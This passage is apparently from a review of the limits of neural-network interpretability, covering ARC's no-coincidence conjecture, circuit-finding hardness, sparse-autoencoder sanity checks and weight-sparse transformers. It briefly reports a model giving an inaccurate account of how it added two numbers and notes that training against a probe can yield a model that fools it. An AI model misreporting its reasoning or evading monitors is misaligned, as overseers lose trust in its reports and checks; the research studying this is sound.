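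Some of these neurons calculate the maximum with one position left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, while leaving out the 9 gives 7. The position that changes the maximum when left out holds the largest number, and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But ARC hasn't managed to match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, so the handmade network doesn't explain how the trained one does the task.

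Testing the network on 10,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. ARC has challenged researchers to match this by reasoning from the weights, and would regard success on most of its larger models as a major breakthrough. Volunteers have since described the behaviour of more neurons in the 432-weight network, but Hilton (2026) still called the models uninterpreted in the summary of a talk on 31 August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

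Researchers have tried and failed to explain some "uninterpreted" networks, but hardly anyone has tried to explain others, so the label doesn't show that some structure has no short description. The 432-weight network doesn't show this either, because a complete list of its weights would fit on a page. But the list doesn't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 60%. There may be a simple reason that nobody has found, or the accuracy may depend on hundreds of small details that no general argument covers.

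### Arithmetic without a general rule

Language models may do arithmetic less neatly than networks trained only to add. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, and another finds its last digit using latents that act as a lookup table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together the paths produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

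A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to identify a sum if the estimate narrows it to ten consecutive whole numbers, because only one of those ten ends in that digit. The lookup table for last digits needs 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000. The description of this method is therefore longer than "a+b" but much shorter than a list of every sum.

A model takes longer to describe if it relies on many overlapping rules of thumb. Suppose a model used 500 of them, such as "if both numbers are between 30 and 50, favour sums near 80", and added up their results. Each rule would be easy to understand. But a faithful explanation would have to list all 500 and how much each one counts, because the model's mistakes would depend on how the rules combined. If the rules had no common pattern that could replace the list, the list would be the shortest faithful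 explanation.

### Interference in a trained language model

The strongest candidate for arbitrary structure is interference weights, the accidental links that Olah and colleagues studied in toy networks. In their harder example, with 128 features packed into 16 dimensions, some of these links were as large as real ones.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for the same problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on real text. The researchers calculated the direct links between its tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs, which gave them about 331 million "virtual" weights. An error term makes up for what the transcoder misses.

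They gave each link two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it:

helpfulness = loss without the link − loss with the link

To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for instance, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct link from "IN" to any output makes "utions" more likely, and "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This link can only make predictions worse, though it usually does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

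Ignoring small links wouldn't separate helpful links from harmful ones, because both occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a much better guide. Removing the least effective 70% of links raised the loss by only about 0.01 from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective links were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful links were still mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness.

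The explanation also remained very long. Removing 85% of the links still left about 50 million, or 17 times as many as the model has weights. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the number of weights in the original model, performance suffered badly. Almost half of the links in a random sample helped on average, though many helped only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the links provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about eight million links. They caution that removing many links at once could do more damage than would be expected from measuring them separately.

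Most of the interference can be removed easily, but the remaining description is still longer than the network. Turner and colleagues think this may be because it describes the model in terms of tokens and latents. The model might, for example, first sort tokens by language or part of speech, and a description that used those groups could need far fewer links. There is a precedent in networks that do modular multiplication, which seemed to use every frequency until someone chose a better transform. But nobody has found such a description for this model.

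### A conjecture that needs no human reader

ARC's optimism comes from a principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. A trained network is surprising in the same way, since a random network would almost never predict text so well. ARC concludes that something about the network's structure must explain its performance.

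ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this belief into a mathematical statement about reversible circuits, which never give two different inputs the same output. Each circuit C takes a string of 3n bits and outputs a string of the same length. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also does. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of the strings, the chance that none of them does is

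(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

The conjecture says that there is a checking program V that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

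- For every circuit with property P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation: it identifies the structure that gives the circuit its unlikely property, and V checks that the structure is there. No person has to understand the advice, so the conjecture avoids the limit on what readers can understand, which worries other optimists. ARC took this approach because it thinks people may not understand the structures that matter for safety. It says explanations that computers can use might one day help detect whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons.

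The conjecture doesn't require the advice to be shorter than the circuit, and ARC suspects that it can be about the same length, apart from small factors. Measured by description length, such advice would be no better than a copy of the network. It would still save a lot of work, because someone with only a copy might have to test all 2ⁿ inputs. The conjecture also doesn't cover how hard the advice is to find.

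If V were not allowed to wrongly accept 1% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. With that allowance, V needs only good evidence for property P, not proof. Relying on evidence also suggests a way to deal with structureless noise. An argument about what is likely can assume that small errors don't all point the same way unless there is a reason to think they do, whereas a proof has to rule that possibility out.

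Not every coincidence needs a reason. In Hilton's example, about 1,000 possibilities can be specified in 10 bits, and each should happen 1% of the time, so around ten should happen by chance. The principle applies only when such coincidences are much more common than chance predicts.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every possible V either rejects all short advice for some circuit with property P or accepts too many random circuits. This would take infinitely many circuits that have the property but that no short advice can distinguish from random ones. A single baffling circuit wouldn't be enough, since V could include it on a built-in list.

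Fully disproving the conjecture would be very hard. If NP equaled coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short proof of it, and V could simply check the proof. So if random circuits rarely have property P, disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which nobody has managed to do. Hilton says ARC would probably abandon the conjecture if random circuits turned out to have the property often, because it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. ARC also thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it.

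*amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. If that assumption holds, disproving any of the stronger versions would also disprove the weaker one.

Any disproof of the conjecture would be about circuits in general, and might rely on a kind of circuit that training never produces. Even so, ARC says that a disproof might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. Continued failure to explain the 432-weight network would not disprove the conjecture, because an explanation can exist even if no one can find it.

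## What mathematical results rule out

No one has proved or disproved ARC's conjecture, but researchers have proved other results about how short a perfect explanation can be, how hard it is to find a good circuit, and whether the evidence supports only one explanation. How much these results matter for real networks depends on their assumptions.

### How short a perfect explanation can be

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses it to compare a network f with an explanation g, which is a simpler function meant to approximate f. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem says:

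if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem also covers explanations of a network's internal steps, because a complete account of the steps determines the outputs. It rules out a perfect explanation shorter than the shortest program, but not one much shorter than the network. For example, a network with a million weights that always adds two digits correctly computes a function with a very short program, so a very short explanation can be perfect. Nobody can use the theorem to find the limit for a particular network, because no general procedure calculates K(f).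 Finding a short program shows that K(f) is at most that long, but there may always be a shorter one.

The theorem also doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. Rao derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, which is the largest error on any single input. For a network that answers yes or no, one mistake makes this error as large as possible, so an explanation that is wrong on one input in a trillion has the same worst-case error as one that is wrong on every input. If the outputs can vary continuously, the bound falls to zero, because a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the right one.

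Average error depends on which inputs come up, so an explanation simpler than the network can have an average error of zero if it is wrong only on inputs that never occur. Rao argues that any simpler explanation must have an average error above zero, but this doesn't follow in such cases. For example, the toy network that adds two digits makes ten patternless mistakes. If those ten sums never come up, "a+b" has an average error of zero, although it is much shorter than a full description of the network.

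Average error has a lower bound when a function has no pattern. Suppose a table gives a random yes or no for each of a very large number of inputs. By a standard result in information theory, a description that gets 99% of the answers right must be about 92% as long as the table. Getting 90% right takes about 53% of the table's length, and 75% takes about 19%.

Rao states a much stronger bound, that almost any explanation shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. That can't be right, because someone could copy three-quarters of the table, give the more common answer for everything else, and get only about an eighth of the answers wrong.

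A network that generalises can't be random throughout, so this bound could apply only to part of it, such as memorised exceptions. The size of that part remains an empirical question.

Rao also shows that smooth functions of many inputs can have very long explanations. One way to describe such a function is to divide the input space into small cells and list a value for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs take 100 cells and ten inputs take ten billion. A list of that length is enough, but some smooth functions need much less. A weighted sum of a thousand inputs, for example, takes only a thousand weights to describe.

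Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The Complexity Gap Theorem supports this if regulators allow no errors. It doesn't rule out requiring explanations to be right on 99.9% of ordinary inputs, or requiring an explanation for each decision. Rao notes that an explanation is generally easier to give when it only has to hold for inputs close to a particular one.

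### How hard it is to find a small circuit

A short explanation may exist but be too hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of ordinary layers of neurons. Transformers contain such layers, so the results are also relevant to neuron circuits in language models.

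One of their problems starts with a network, an input and a number u. The task is to find a "sufficient" circuit of at most u neurons, meaning one that gives the same output as the whole network when every other neuron is set to zero. This problem is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, in this case by running the circuit.

Such proofs usually show how to turn a puzzle known to be hard into a network. In a simplified example, 40 warehouses each supply several towns. The network has one neuron for each warehouse, all of them on, and one for each town, which turns on if the neuron for at least one of its warehouses is on. An output neuron turns on only if every town's neuron is on. The smallest sufficient circuit contains the neurons for the smallest set of warehouses that can supply every town. Finding that set is a classic NP-hard problem,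 and there are about 848 million possible sets of ten warehouses alone. A method that quickly found the smallest circuit in every network would also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still. One run shows whether a proposed circuit works on a single input. But a network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has more than 10³⁰ possible inputs, so even testing a proposed circuit on all of them may require an enormous search. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why some circuits pass tests on a dataset and then fail on other inputs.

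Their results include the following:

| What to find | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete, as far as anyone knows |
| A set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A set of at most u neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it can't do without | Tractable | Unknown |
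| Neurons that are active on one set of inputs but not on another | Tractable | Unknown |

Finding neurons that respond to a concept, as in the last row, takes little computation because a computer can check the neurons one at a time. Much more computation may be needed to find the smallest group of neurons that produces a behaviour.

Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one of the numbers in them is small. If finding a circuit of k neurons in a network of n neurons takes 2ᵏ × n steps, then finding a 20-neuron circuit in a 1,000-neuron network takes about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. If it takes nᵏ steps, the same search takes 10⁶⁰ steps. Adolfi and colleagues showed that a method of the faster kind is very unlikely to exist for finding sufficient circuits, even if the circuit and the network's weights are small and the network has few layers.

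Finding a circuit that is close to the smallest is also hard. Unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within any percentage that a researcher chooses. This is also true of several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally.

Researchers can efficiently find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, the kind in the fourth row of the table. One way is to list a network's neurons in any order and find a point in the list where turning off one more neuron makes the output wrong. Suppose a network of a million neurons still gives the right output with the first 600,000 off, but not with the first 600,001 off. The remaining 400,000 neurons are a sufficient circuit, and neuron 600,001 is essential to it. A computer can find such a point in about 20 runs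 by repeatedly halving the range in which the output must change. However, most of those 400,000 neurons might be doing nothing useful.

Adolfi and colleagues think that current methods succeed because they are good at finding circuits like this. One popular method from 2023 goes through the components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect on the behaviour. Because it runs quickly, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, so its circuits may contain unnecessary parts, fail on new inputs, and vary with the task and the settings.

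### Why worst-case hardness may not apply

These theorems apply to methods that must work on every possible network, including those built to encode a puzzle. Trained networks may be much easier to explain. Training a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people routinely train large ones.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, for example because many different circuits can do the same job. But they say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. Some of that disagreement may come from the tests rather than the difficulty of the search, because the choice of ablation alone can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one.

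To find circuits that only have to work on given inputs, Adolfi and colleagues suggest using programs that solve satisfiability, a standard logic problem. These programs often handle large cases well, and an efficient procedure can translate any NP-complete problem into satisfiability. The same translation isn't available for circuits that must work on all inputs.

An explanation also doesn't need to use the smallest circuit to be faithful. If the smallest has 100 neurons and a researcher finds one with 120, the explanation is 20% longer but can be just as faithful. The hardness results therefore limit the search for explanations, and mostly the search for the shortest one.

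### Several explanations that fit the same network

Even with unlimited computing power, researchers may not be able to tell which explanation is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would allow only one value for it. For example, knowing that x + y = 10 identifies the sum but not x or y. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a lack of identifiability helps explain why interpretability findings are often false, vary a lot or fail to generalise.

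A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and answers yes when exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(a − b)

h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

The network calculates h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ and answers yes if the total is above 0.5.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
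| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to keep some of the neurons and set the rest to zero, and six of them give the right answer on all four inputs. The two smallest circuits, h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, have no neurons in common and work differently. The first checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, while the second checks for a without b, or b without a.

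Researchers usually look for a circuit and then interpret it, or start with a likely algorithm and look for activations that match its steps. Neither approach gives a unique result here. Searching for circuits turns up six, and starting with either of the two algorithms turns up neurons that match it perfectly.

A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. The neuron h₁ could represent whether at least one input is 1, or how many inputs are 1. Copying the values of h₁ and h₂ from other inputs into the network wouldn't show which interpretation is right to someone who sees only the yes-or-no answers, because both predict the same answer every time. Similarly, training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer from different starting values can produce different latents.

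### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

If an explanation of a trained network is correct, the method that produced it shouldn't work equally well on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which the standard analysis of the time failed a similar check. Researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and the analysis still found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper reports that several interpretability methods, including SAEs and even some that rely on interventions, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

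Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs in the same way on the trained models, on versions where they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and on the models as they were before training.

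A language model wrote a description of the texts that activated each latent. To score the latent, a language model then used the description to judge whether marked words in new texts were the ones that activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In many cases, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that an SAE has captured anything the network learned.

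The likely reason is that text has structure even when the network's weights are random. A random network receives the word "Tuesday" as the same list of numbers every time and processes those numbers in the same way. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is accurately described as "active on the word Tuesday". To check this, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random list of numbers each time the word appeared. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

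In that sense, the SAEs may have described the random networks faithfully. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does something simple, such as preserving the patterns in its input, and an SAE might capture this. But a high score would not be evidence of learned computation.

A different measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues checked whether each latent responded to one token or to many. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if the model was building more abstract features. In random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, even in later layers.

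The scores don't always overlap, either. The overlap was smaller for the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. Another study found SAEs were much better at extracting meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the way individual words are.

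### Dictionaries that hardly learn

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE and leaves the network unchanged. This is the experiment in which partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for the descriptions of their latents, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers froze either the encoder, which calculates each latent's strength, or the decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. In a third version, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move slightly.

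Splicing these SAEs' reconstructions into the language model gave similar results. The frozen versions did modestly worse than trained SAEs, while the soft-frozen one closely matched them and sometimes did better. The researchers also tried to detect concepts using five latents at a time, in case groups of latents captured something single ones missed. The frozen versions were only 3–8% behind the trained SAEs.

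Random directions are very unlikely to match a network's features. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature typically has a similarity of only about 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. A dictionary can therefore score well even if hardly any of its directions are features of the network.

One reason may be that the encoder still learns when the decoder is frozen. A latent can learn to activate on the right texts, which is all the description test measures, while adding a nearly arbitrary direction to the reconstruction. The other latents can then offset some of the resulting error.

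These controls weaken the evidence from earlier tests, but they don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. Only the 0.03 difference between the description scores is evidence that training helped. The same trained SAE might be far ahead on a test where random dictionaries did badly.

### Tests that separate explanations

One such test, the harder one that Shi and colleagues describe, involves editing a few latents to control a known circuit. It distinguished a frozen dictionary from trained ones. This makes sense because editing a latent changes the activations along its decoder direction, and if that direction is random, the edit is unlikely to change what later layers use. The evidence is still limited, and controlling one known circuit doesn't show that the rest of a dictionary is right.

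*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives, not just against chance. In the network with four neurons, for example, measuring the total as well as the answer shows that each pair of neurons supplies only half of the total when the answer is yes. Removing either pair leaves the answers unchanged, but removing both makes the network always answer no, so the correct explanation is that the network does the same job in two ways at once.

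Neuroscientists have used the same approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had planned a movement and were waiting to make it. Neurons on both sides of the brain were active during the wait, and each side might have been maintaining the plan by itself, or the two might have been helping each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

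### Explanations that don't compete

Two explanations can also differ without either being wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study life at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and they don't expect only one of these levels to be correct. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does. The best division may depend on whether they want to control the network's outputs or detect deception.

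Some apparent disagreements between explanations are harmless. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can learn different latents that cover the same subspace, meaning the same set of combined directions. Similarly, people can fully describe any point on a map by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west. Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training stages and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. That variation may not matter to a researcher who wants to know the algorithm.

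The two interpretations of h₁ are also compatible, since if you know how many inputs are 1, you know whether any are. The matrix and coset accounts of networks trained on group operations are compatible too.

This reply works only when the explanations agree about what the network will do. Suppose someone tests the four-neuron network on every input except 1, 1. Neuron h₁ alone then passes as a sufficient circuit, and "the network answers yes if at least one input is 1" looks like a perfect explanation. That explanation gives the wrong answer on the untested input, so it isn't equivalent to the correct one. With only four inputs, anyone can find the mistake by trying them all. Compact proofs can cover every input without trying each one, but so far researchers have managed them only for very small networks. Nobody can test a language model on more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs,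 so several explanations that disagree about the rest could all pass the tests.

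## Whether networks can be trained to be explainable

If the networks themselves partly limit how faithful explanations can be, researchers may be able to raise that limit by changing the networks. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not people can follow how the network computes them. Several groups have therefore added constraints that favour simpler computation.

### Softmax linear units

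An early attempt at Anthropic changed the function that a neuron layer applies to its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares. When each neuron's activation is multiplied by its share, a single strongly active neuron keeps nearly all its activation, so (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes. A pattern spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favours features that line up with individual neurons.

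On its own, the change made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation and rescales the rest to a standard size. They judged neurons without knowing which model each came from. A neuron counted as readable if, within a minute or two, they could find one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, which could be chance, given that they sampled 60 neurons from each version.

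But normalisation can also bring back the spread-out features. For example, SoLU turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalisation turns that back into (1, −1, 1, −1). One of the researchers informally checked for this by sorting about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of the weakly activating examples had nothing to do with those words. Elhage and colleagues suspected that features were hidden in their models' weak activations, where they might be even harder to study than in an ordinary model. They later lost confidence in their readability test because it covered only strong activations, so the increase in readable neurons didn't mean that less of the network was unexplained.

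### Forcing most weights to zero

In November 2025 Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes a way to train networks with few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

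The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node was a neuron, a single number used by an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible, mean-ablating the nodes that were off. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

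The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits for the same tasks in a dense model (an ordinary one, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Each circuit reached the target loss with everything else ablated, so it was sufficient for its task. It was also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. Testing for necessity can rule out some explanations that pass the sufficiency test, such as the circuit of h₁ and h₂ in the four-neuron network.

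### A circuit for closing quotation marks

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first neuron layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and attends most where they match. The first neuron supplies the key and the query is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
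3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

Even this description is slightly incomplete. When the researchers made the query exactly constant across all the training text, the loss rose about 18% as much as when they removed the query altogether, though both increases were tiny. The two neurons and the head's two channels also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them, so it doesn't explain everything those parts do.

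A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The average falls as more text is added, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the full model did. Correctly predicting an error on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit is better evidence for the explanation than an ablation score.

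These examples are favourable, however. The researchers interpreted circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need AI systems to interpret. They also accept that such models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

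### The cost in capability and compute

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. The researchers think their training method can be improved a lot, but that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way.

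In a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. The extra width also makes an exact description of the model only slightly longer. The description has to give each nonzero weight's position, but quadrupling the number of possible positions adds only two bits per weight.

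So far, though, the researchers have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. In complex tasks, many concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other functions. Wider models might fix this, or a little superposition might be so useful that training always produces some.

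The extra compute required doesn't seem to have fallen much since. The code that Drori released with *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) trained about three times as fast as OpenAI's in Drori's tests, which is only a small reduction in an overhead of 100 to 1,000 times. Barez and colleagues still give unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitation.

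### Whether the smaller circuits are faithful

Drori reproduced OpenAI's main results on models trained on simple stories, using tasks such as choosing a pronoun to match a name, but also presented four lines of evidence suggesting that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations.

This is a natural concern because the search for these circuits rewards any set of nodes that gives the right answers while the other nodes are frozen, even if the full model reaches its answers differently. OpenAI's researchers also rescaled each circuit's outputs after pruning, because the circuits were often overconfident or underconfident, and said it was unclear whether this was justified in general. A circuit one-sixteenth the size is easier to read, but its size is not evidence that it is faithful.

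Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time instead of choosing tasks, and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current token is a digit". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

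Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% of those from Drori's, compared with 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Sparse models therefore have a large advantage, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Some of those weights may have simple roles that the rules couldn't express, because the rules used only nearby tokens and couldn't describe conditions such as "inside quoted text". Even a successful rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

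Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zero weights need no explanation, so most weights in a sparse model are explained. But counting zeros makes sparse models look better than they should, since a network with only zero weights would score 100%.

### Making attention sparse after training

A cheaper approach starts with a model that someone has already trained. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each connection between two tokens in an attention head. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Further training then minimised the number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target:

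minimise (expected number of open gates), subject to loss ≤ τ

Here τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. The training procedure automatically increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below τ and reduces it when the loss is above τ.

This left only 0.22% of attention connections active in GPT-2 small and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The target losses were slightly higher than the originals, 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 showed that even a small rise can cancel the gains from a lot of training.

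Circuits became much smaller. When GPT-2 copied a sequence of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, down from 61 in the original model. Across all the tasks, the circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to explain the attention patterns that attribution graphs usually take as given. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the latents for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original GPT-2. With so few heads to examine, Draye and colleagues could trace what directed the heads' attention, and found that latents for both "opposite" and "large" contributed.

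The penalty for making attention readable has therefore fallen much more than the penalty for making weights sparse. But the method leaves the neuron layers dense, and the GPT-2 experiments used passages of only 64 tokens. The further training also changes the model, so a faithful explanation of the sparse version may be wrong about the original, even when their predictions are almost the same.

### Training with interpretability tools

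Other researchers want to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on maths problems solved in pirate slang. Researchers might try to teach it only the maths by removing the direction for pirate slang from every training update. This fails because the model learns to represent the slang in another way, much as models trained with SoLU still had spread-out features.

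Training a model to avoid setting off a probe can similarly produce a model that fools the probe. Goodfire reports some success in avoiding this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. In its experiments, a probe for hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) still worked after billions of tokens of training. This is encouraging, but Goodfire is promoting the approach, and a working probe doesn't explain how the model produces a hallucination.

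A tool used to train a model is no longer an independent test of that model. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Weight-sparse training is less exposed to this problem because it limits the number of connections without directly rewarding small circuits.

### From a sparse model to a dense one

A readable sparse model shows that a task can be done in a readable way, but a dense model may do it differently, so an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the dense one. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention, and both gave correct answers. The sparse one attended to the digits it needed to add and then to any carried digit, while the ordinary one spread information about each token across all positions.

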